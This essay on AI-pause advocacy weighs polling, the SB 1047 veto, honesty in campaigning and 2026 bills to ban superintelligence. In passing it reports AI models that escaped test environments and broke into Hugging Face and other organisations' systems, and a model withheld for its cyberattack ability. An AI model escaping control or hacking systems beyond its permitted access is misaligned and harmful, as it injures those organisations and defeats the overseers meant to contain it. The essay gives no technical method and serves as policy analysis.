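In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (October 2023), Stephen Clare argued against asking for a pause and took opponents of new housing as his model. They rarely say they are against houses. Instead, they ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, and if no builder can meet those conditions, nothing gets built. Clare's example was the Campaign to Protect Rural England, which helped shape England's planning system in the 1940s and whose name doesn't mention stopping housebuilding.

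Clare suggested asking companies to prove that new AI systems are safe before releasing or even training them. Companies would have to undergo independent audits, report publicly on risks and compensate workers whose jobs disappear. He thought politicians would accept this more easily than a pause, and that it was closer to what most worried people want, which is for progress to be safe rather than to stop.

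Readers objected to the analogy on several grounds. Activists against genetically modified crops and nuclear power named the technology they opposed, and often succeeded. Housebuilders are also far weaker than AI companies, and housing involves no rivalry between great powers. Another reader pointed out that if nobody can yet prove an advanced AI system safe, a rule that requires proof amounts to a pause.

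A demand for proof would give campaigners much of what they want, but it is also exactly what a company afraid of a slippery slope expects: a condition that sounds reasonable but stops development in practice. Clare's method works best when opponents don't recognise it, but he described it on a public forum, where they can read it.

Newer polls also support the earlier reply that the public doesn't find a pause extreme. In Verasight's summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, 67 percent favoured pausing the development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16 percent were opposed (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove safety, though it campaigns for limits on AI and paid for its own survey.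 With this much support, asking for a pause is unlikely to ruin a campaigner's reputation with voters.

### The lesson of SB 1047

Large AI companies and investors also fought a more modest request, California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered only very large and expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to publish safety protocols, undergo yearly independent audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. It would also have made them liable for some severe harms. Some investors claimed that the bill would send software developers to prison. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

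Weiss-Blatt blames the campaigners, who she says frighten politicians into supporting strict rules, a choice the politicians later regret. She notes that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, worked on it with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who had put the probability of doom at 80 percent. But Newsom's stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. Companies would also have had reasons to fight the liability rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

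One commenter on AI policy, who is glad PauseAI exists, thinks anyone who supports a pause will face the same attacks. If someone says "I want a Pause, but I am willing to negotiate", opponents can quote only the first half and claim that this person wants to throw away America's lead over its rivals or bomb data centres. In the commenter's view, it would not help that most supporters want a pause by treaty, because opponents of SB 1047 said many false things and won. The commenter prefers to ask for reporting and transparency, which are harder to attack.

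Supporters of a mass movement draw the opposite conclusion from the veto. One of them argues that if companies will fight even a bill as light as SB 1047, campaigners gain nothing by moderating their requests and should instead work to make a pause politically plausible.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 supports the claim that a modest bill can meet fierce opposition. It doesn't show that a bolder bill would have done better, and SB 1047 did at least reach the governor's desk. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener that relies mainly on transparency. If the aim is to pass something, the two outcomes are evidence for asking for less. But the later law is far weaker than a ban or even a pause, and its passage alone doesn't make either more likely.

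### The dispute over honesty

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, thinks that asking for less than one believes necessary is often dishonest. He and a co-author who signs as Gabe made the charge in October 2023, in an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy and Gabe describe a line of reasoning they say they heard from many people who worry about AI:

- It would be best to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), but that isn't feasible.
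- Anyone who asks for it will lose influence over what is feasible.
- It is therefore better to promote a feasible policy and be tactful about the rest, without stating outright lies.

Leahy and Gabe call this lying. In their view, people lie whenever they hide a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their motive.

Leahy and Gabe also think that hiding one's real position is bad strategy. Their example is responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises stricter safeguards as its models become more capable. They say many people loudly praised these policies while privately thinking that all progress towards AGI should stop. As a result, they say, politicians and others told the pair that they were a minority even among people who worked on AI safety, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could present a moratorium as the most extreme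 version of an extreme position. They argue that people who feel constrained by the Overton window are themselves setting its limits.

This is a serious point if many experts hold the view in private. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people became more willing to express an unpopular view once they thought it was popular, so each expert who speaks up might make it easier for the next. But one commenter doubted that most people at AI companies and large funders agree with Leahy and Gabe, and if they don't, the essay treats ordinary disagreement as concealment.

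Another commenter gave the main defence of compromise, arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, as long as they don't pretend that $15 is what they want. Similarly, someone can think that a perfect society would stop AI development and still sincerely support safety policies for the society that exists. A third commenter, who works in animal advocacy, added that social movements would have achieved very little if they had never compromised.

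That seems right, but it doesn't protect every campaigner. The minimum-wage campaigner thinks $15 is better than the current wage, but a treaty campaigner who agrees with dvd that a treaty would do nothing by itself wants it only for what it might lead to. If they tell legislators that the treaty itself would make the world safer, they are misleading them. If they admit their real reason, they give opponents a reason to fight it. Campaigners who think the treaty would do some good can avoid this dilemma by saying that they want it for its own sake and would also like a ban.

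In harder cases, a person answers the question but leaves out the main thing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this at a hearing in May 2023 and then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. Most people would hesitate to call that a lie, but it could easily have misled a listener about what he feared.

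Alexander doubts that either side has shown its message to be more effective. If one had, the argument about honesty might matter less. He once asked MIRI why he should recommend it for a grant over organisations with more prestigious staff, and it answered that it had moral clarity. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might turn against AI if someone stated the danger plainly. People who favour small steps think a moderate tone keeps them welcome in universities, companies and government. Alexander, a moderate himself, says both sides sincerely believe their positions and "coincidentally" think their own message is also better publicity.

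MIRI and the moderates each claim that what they already want to say is what will work. That is a reason to distrust both claims, since people like to believe this about their own message. Both may also be partly right, because MIRI is talking about the public and the moderates are mostly talking about officials.

### How AI could become a partisan issue

The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. A treaty that became one party's cause would therefore almost certainly fail there.

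Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks campaigns for a pause make this kind of failure more likely. In *Press Play To Continue*, he discusses a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with their concerns, but Leicht doesn't find an alliance of the populist left and right encouraging. Such alliances have formed before, for instance over capping credit card interest rates, and have passed very little. Moderate Democrats called the moratorium "idiocy" and "China First" within hours.

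Leicht expects more of this, because condemning a pause is an easy way for legislators to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology or growth. He concludes that a radical flank can't help here, since no moderate group is making a milder version of the same demand.

His two points support different conclusions. A legislator who condemns a moratorium to make audits or a mild treaty look reasonable is using the contrast effect. That could raise *p*, but it would do this by teaching people to see a stronger measure as foolish. Leicht answers that the moderates' proposals barely address catastrophic risk, so supporters of a pause would gain nothing from them. He also fears that an anti-AI coalition would pass a purely national moratorium before an election and leave the treaty for later, and that development would then move to other countries.

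One critic replied that Leicht assumes the politics will stay roughly as they are. The critic argued that a pause is such a large request that it would probably pass only if many people had come to understand the danger, and that those people would also see why it had to be international. Leicht's preferred plan starts with transparency, followed by independent audits, and ends with unspecified "surgical" interventions. The critic asked what he would do if the first two steps showed there was no acceptable way to continue.

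American voters were not divided by party over AI in a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025. Trust in scientists to look after the public's interests did differ by party, so a campaign that relies mainly on scientific authority might still divide voters along party lines. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the signatories of the 2025 statement against superintelligence ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon.

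*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found Democrats and Republicans within a few points of each other on most safety rules. For example, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. International coordination had less support, from 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans. Voters could still divide once party leaders campaign on opposite sides, as they have on climate change.

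### Tests of messages about AI

To settle whether demanding a ban provokes opposition or costs a group credibility, an experiment would have to present the demand to only some participants, then ask all of them what they think of a treaty and of the group that made the demand. Existing studies address narrower questions, but they show that the public's reaction depends heavily on which other proposals are available.

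The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, including a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| No local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
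| No local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. This is similar to the temporary ban that only 21 percent chose over standards. The wording differed, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys, but the largest difference is probably that the question about the ban offered an alternative. High support for a pause in polls like Verasight's therefore shows that people can accept a pause, but not that they would choose it over a milder rule. This is some evidence for Lermen's worry that a reasonable alternative draws support away from a ban. However, the institute favours regulation and recruited participants from online panels that people choose to join.

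The largest experiment concerned jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, invented for the study, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

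Participants could also sign a real petition. In the control group, 45 percent said they were willing to, but only about 3 percent of the whole sample signed. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people roughly 3 points less willing. Overall, the statements reduced support for the more extreme petitions and had the most effect on people whose beliefs they contradicted. These results are mildly reassuring about polarisation but less encouraging for anyone who hopes that making AI a central political issue will produce a movement, though a warning about extinction could work differently from one about jobs.

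Warnings about extinction seem to mobilise people poorly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore get attention but provoke people into dismissing it.

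Trippenbach and colleagues propose mobilising people around everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risk. Leahy and Gabe would presumably object if campaigners kept quiet about the larger risk. Another problem is practical, as voters who join a campaign to protect children or jobs may be satisfied by a law that does only that.

More recent focus groups suggest that campaigners can mention both familiar harms and catastrophic risks. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions, in July and August 2026, with liberal and conservative men and women. The first script used warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk to make catastrophe plausible, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. The second started with familiar complaints, such as harm to children, and then described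 an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other computer systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future risks that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed believable.

The comparison between the two rounds is rough, because Engagious changed other parts of the script and does not report the number of participants. The researchers were also looking for an effective case for safety rules. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed rules, none of which was a ban, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need the most frightening argument to win modest measures.

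Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation". Some of the conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A treaty may be easier to defend to them than a national pause because it can address the objection that limits on AI would hand China the lead.

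## What became acceptable to propose on AI between 2023 and 2026

When Holly Elmore began organising PauseAI's American branch in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible. Three years later, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence permanently. No treaty limited AI development in the meantime, so something else made those bills possible. The period is still a useful test of the argument, because governments and companies took several smaller steps that might have made a larger one more acceptable.

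### How to measure a shift

Elmore thinks people are bad at noticing that the window has moved because they forget what they used to believe. In her account, people remember where they stood relative to everyone else, such as being kinder or more progressive than average. They then combine that memory with today's standards and conclude that they always held today's view. She recalls that almost none of the older adults around her supported same-sex marriage in 2000, and says such people aren't lying when they now claim they did.

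If Elmore is right, asking people in 2026 whether a ban on superintelligence would have shocked them in 2023 would understate the change. But campaigners have an incentive to overstate it, because a fast-moving window makes their work look successful, and much of Elmore's own evidence is her memory of what people told her. It is safer to rely on records from the time, such as answers to a repeated poll question, bills and signed statements.

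The polls on a pause used different questions. Rethink Priorities estimated 51 percent support in 2023 and Verasight found 67 percent in 2025, but only Verasight's question limited the pause to AI that can outperform humans and included a condition for ending it. YouGov's 2023 polls were already up to ten points above Rethink Priorities' estimate, so a change of wording or method could account for much of the 16-point difference. Support may have risen a little or hardly at all.

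Most Americans seem to have accepted a pause well before many politicians would propose one. Elmore raised this with the Berkeley experts at the time, and they answered that voters didn't care enough about AI for it to matter. Voters seem to care more now. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from the congressional elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But that result combines AI with data centres, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* says concerns about electricity prices and noise drive much of the opposition to data centres. Someone who votes on those concerns may have no opinion about superintelligence.

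Bills are easier to date than opinions, but introducing one takes little support, since a single member of Congress can do it. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, members of the British Parliament often use their own bills to draw attention to an issue and rarely expect them to become law. A bill therefore shows that at least one politician thinks they can politically survive proposing it. The number and seniority of its supporters are better evidence of where the Overton window is.

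Many of the best-known public endorsements come from people who don't need votes. Elmore cites Mitt Romney, who had already left the Senate when he called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority" in 2026. She also cites a former White House AI adviser who had wanted to "let the private sector cook". He later shared an article arguing that AI development should stop immediately if its leaders' warnings are true, and wrote "Yes". Someone who thinks the warnings are false could also agree with that argument.

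### From a six-month pause to a ban

The open letter of March 2023 called only for a pause of at least six months. The statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

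In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI had been recruiting legislators one at a time. Andrea Miotti, who drafted the 2023 treaty on a compute cap, founded and runs it. California Insider reported that its campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, including a former defence secretary. In February 2026, Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, asked Britain to lead negotiations on a halt. Hunt had served as a minister under three prime ministers, though members of the House of Lords don't face elections. He also reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

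ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which was online by May 2026, would ban superintelligence in Britain "as a first step toward an international agreement". This reverses the treaty argument, which puts the agreement first. In June, Miotti argued in the magazine Persuasion for an international ban. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is named only in an event notice above the article, though some people attribute the article to him.

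Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. That month an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also appeared. In September the proposals came faster:

- **8 September.** Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons. The government would not support a ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).
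- **About the same time.** Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- **12 September.** Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026).
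- **By 14 September.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* covered. They formally introduced it on 23 and 24 September.
- **By 15 September.** More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government called a ban the wrong approach.
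- **21 to 23 September.** At the United Nations, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control. President Trump, who had already dismissed calls for guardrails at home, rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts in *Statement* (2026).
- **29 September.** Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

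The two bills define superintelligence differently. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Sobel's bill defines it as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or get around the human authorities responsible for it. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system.

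The American bill described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. It would also pause work on any unreleased or new system that takes at least 10²⁵ operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules. That threshold is ten times MIRI's proposed ceiling but a fiftieth of the computation used in the largest training runs of 2025, so the pause would stop most work at the leading companies. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

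MIRI's team thought its draft agreement lacked political support. Within a year of the draft, members of Congress had proposed a US bill that was almost as strict. The bill also calls for international agreements, though it can't create them.

Support grew in the autumn, but no new law passed. Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, used a Commons debate on 26 October to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement, as Mansfield reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026). Sobel's bill was scheduled for its next debate on 13 November, but Mondaq expected it to make little further progress without government support. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, said a pause and a ban should be at the top of the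 party's agenda "on day 1".

The party's leaders had not gone nearly that far. Lau and colleagues describe an argument over whether the new House should have a special committee on AI, in which some incoming committee heads lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. By early December both versions of the American bill were still in committee. Some elected politicians could now propose a ban, but neither country was close to enacting one.

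### Advocacy, capability and events

The bills followed soon after the summer's incidents, but ControlAI's bill existed before the attack on Hugging Face, and the group had said it would soon find MPs to introduce it. The contents of Sobel's bill therefore can't be a response to the attack, though the attack may explain how many people paid attention when he introduced it.

More capable AI had also changed American policy by June. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at carrying out cyberattacks. In Persuasion, Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The Trump administration set up voluntary pre-release reviews of new models. It then used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a scaled-back version called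 Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both.

Elmore calls this a "partial pause", which stretches the word, because the order concerned who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. Still, an administration that had opposed most regulation had forced a leading company to withdraw its best products. The officials responsible acted out of concern for national security and didn't need to accept any argument about extinction.

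The Jakarta Post argues that treating AI as a national security question matters more than whether Parliament passes a ban, because governments will then accept larger economic costs to control AI and trust voluntary promises less. If so, the Overton window moved partly because politicians began to see AI as a security issue, and strict measures were already normal for such issues. That helps explain why the British bill defines superintelligence by its threat to the authorities rather than by how intelligent it is. But a government that sees AI as a security issue may also want to be the first to build the most powerful systems.

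Coxon's resignation is the event campaigners link most directly to a political result. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians came three days after Coxon's warning. But in July Sobel had described a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who already supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. If most of the 70 came from that group, the resignation gave existing supporters a reason to speak up and won over few new ones. Comparing the two lists of names would show how many of the 70 were already supporters.

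The coalition's size gives a rough idea of what happened before that. According to Miotti, it reached 100 supporters in December 2025, after about a year. It grew by about 25 in the next seven months. Both totals are minimums, but there is no sign that recruitment was speeding up before the summer. If support for a ban jumped in September, a steady campaign would not explain the jump on its own.

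In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes set out PauseAI's theory of how a pause could become possible. They expect this to happen in a short period after some triggering event, when many people suddenly want to act. They think only a movement that already exists can use such a moment, and that experts must have worked out the policy beforehand. They illustrate what is missing with the example of Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support. Her case closely fits the idea of a politician held back by the Overton window, but it is only one case, and da Rui and Fournes were asking readers for money to build the support she wanted.

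Comparing countries gives their theory some support. Every government heard about the attack, but they responded differently. In Britain, where campaigners had a bill and a list of sympathetic legislators, dozens of those legislators asked for a ban. The 22 countries at the United Nations agreed only that humans should stay in control. The United States is a mixed case. Miotti says ControlAI had also been showing congressional offices a draft, but the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced went further by adding a general pause. Other differences between the countries, such as how much each hopes to earn from AI, could matter just as much.

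Some people who want a treaty think campaigners have a smaller role, because political will comes mainly from AI progress that ordinary people can see, such as job losses and systems that behave like people. They consider arguing about the Overton window mostly wasted effort and think advocates should spend their time preparing an agreement that governments can sign once people are alarmed. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this view. Politicians reacted far more quickly to AI agents breaking into real companies than they had to years of warnings, though the alarm came from hacking and not from unemployment.

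Timing is a problem for this view. Treaties take years to negotiate, and by the time AI is visibly taking jobs and acting on its own, a company may already be developing a system that could escape control. The view's supporters accept that an emergency order might be the only tool quick enough. The export controls on Mythos and Fable 5 fit that prediction well, since the government imposed them without a treaty, using powers it already had.

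Preparation alone was also not enough. MIRI's detailed draft agreement had been available since November 2025, but neither the United States nor China took it up after the attack. A draft is useful when someone in government already wants something like it. Events seem to have determined when politicians acted in 2026, while earlier advocacy seems to have influenced what some of them asked for. We can't tell from one summer how much each contributed to the change.

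### Pacing and prohibition

Amodei's September essay offered politicians milder measures than a ban. Companies would admit independent evaluators with access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would control the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

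| Proposal | What it would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | Developing or using superintelligence in Britain | No end date |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Developing or using superintelligence in the United States | No end date |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Developing systems that take at least 10²⁵ operations to train | A new department has its staff and safety rules |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to help build a more capable one | 60 to 90 days have passed |
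| Amodei's pacing rule | Training or deploying models above set levels of ability | Safety measures have caught up |
| OpenAI's limits | Building systems beyond an agreed level | Developers show that their safeguards are sufficient |

Miotti objects that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" because AI development would still lead to the same place. Sanders made the same point when he announced his bill, saying that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas ..." (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

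By a rough calculation, a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model might delay superintelligence by 12 to 18 months. This assumes a company that builds a more capable model every 180 days, each with help from the last, and would otherwise reach superintelligence in three years. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), an article in Greek, Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would add less than three months. The real delay would probably be shorter still, because researchers could do other work while they waited.

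Even so, "nothing" is too strong. The treaty argument depends on having time for a later step, and a ban that legislators are years from passing also needs time. Someone who thinks superintelligence must never exist should still want an extra year to persuade others. The delay would hurt their cause only if it also reduced demand for a ban.

Amodei argues for slowing AI development rather than stopping it, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Slowing down is meant to give safety work time to catch up. For example, he postponed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how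 reliably it does what its developers intend). InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to such work and more than 100 others were due to follow.

Miotti would answer that this catch-up may never happen. In Persuasion he argues that nobody has a technical solution in sight for controlling AI much smarter than people, and that understanding of these systems is falling further behind their abilities. He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can learn to control superintelligence in time, and much less about whether a few months' delay is useful.

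The pacing rule in Amodei's proposal matters more than the waiting period because it would let governments block training when a model's abilities outran its safeguards. If safeguards never became good enough, the rule would work as the ban Miotti wants. OpenAI's proposal has the same form. Altman and Greg Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than do it in a way that gives up human control. Altman avoided mentioning extinction in his 2023 Senate testimony, so what he will say in public has changed a good deal.

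Whether such a rule would stop anything depends on who decides that safeguards are sufficient. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to do the testing. OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared measures, and suggests starting with whether they can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI also expects the limits to change as safeguards improve. Companies that want to continue would press for tests they can pass. Officials enforcing a ban would also have to decide whether a system counts as superintelligence, but no company could satisfy the ban by passing a test.

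Companies may also have a commercial reason to support making pacing compulsory. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anews reports that it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A company that has already slowed down gains from a rule that makes its rivals slow down too. This is one of the few ways a voluntary measure could create support for a compulsory one. But it gives companies no reason to want a permanent ban, because a ban would remove the product they are competing to build.

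The worry that pacing will replace prohibition is a case of the substitution effect, and it mainly concerns politicians who have not yet committed themselves. Supporters of a ban have not lost interest. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar answered Amodei's November proposal the same evening by promoting his own bill. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed pacing but asked for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. These people would probably have rejected any substitute. But a legislator who was reluctantly considering the ban in September may find a 90-day wait backed by a leading AI company much easier to support.

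No legislature has adopted pacing either, so there is little to substitute so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The contrast effect might still help them. Sobel introduced his bill four days before Amodei's first essay, and a waiting period looks modest next to prison sentences and a permanent ban. But that effect is hard to see in the record, since Amodei was responding to how quickly AI was improving and might well have written the same essay without either bill.

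In 2023, some people in AI governance said that their moderate colleagues privately supported strong regulation and would say so publicly when the time was right. Others doubted this even then. In 2026 the leaders of two of the largest AI companies publicly accepted limits on development, but Amodei still rejects a pause. He, at least, seems to want only the milder measures. Many of the moderates whom campaigners expect to join them later may also simply disagree with stronger ones.

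### Smaller steps and what followed them

By December 2026, no moderate AI measure had clearly led to a stronger one by changing what people would accept, though several sequences of measures look like possible examples.

Binding export controls on Mythos and Fable 5 followed the White House's voluntary reviews of new models. But Mythos's hacking abilities seem enough to explain both measures, since they were already known and had prompted the reviews. The reviews could still have helped lead to the controls if they showed officials something alarming.

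Members of ControlAI's coalition had backed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and some presumably went on to ask for a ban, which resembles the foot-in-the-door effect. But even if all 70 or so signatories of the September letter came from the coalition of about 125, only a little over half of its members had asked for a ban by then. Agreeing to the first request may also have made no difference. The legislators who signed the first statement were likely to be the most worried ones, and between the two requests they had read about the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

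Before his bill, Sobel had argued for an emergency power to shut AI systems down. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time, which a later ban could have reused. The amendment was designed as a stepping stone, but Mondaq reports that the government rejected the idea. A similar American proposal also failed. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican senator, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Legislators in both countries proposed bans without first winning the milder measure, though its failure may not have encouraged anyone to do so.

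Amodei called for legislation two months after the White House accord. He welcomed the accord but argued that one company abandoning its promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom. His argument is a good example of how a weak measure can reveal the need for a stronger one. But he had already asked governments to help control the pace of AI before anyone signed the accord, so the accord may not have led to his call for legislation. Trump's administration, which obtained the voluntary promises, has also ruled out compulsory licensing of new models and has shown no sign of making the promises binding.

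Amodei says small steps can also spread through a "Race to the Top". When one company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers begin to favour that company, and rivals copy the practice to compete. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September, and within weeks the accord recommended something similar for the whole industry. This spread a moderate measure to more companies without making it stricter.

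The closest thing to a first international step is the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September. MIRI's hypothetical path to a full agreement also includes secure channels between officials as an early step. Neither government has promised the binding commitments that come later on that path. If both promised them after using the hotline for a while, and officials said the experience had changed their minds, the treaty argument would have its first real example in AI.
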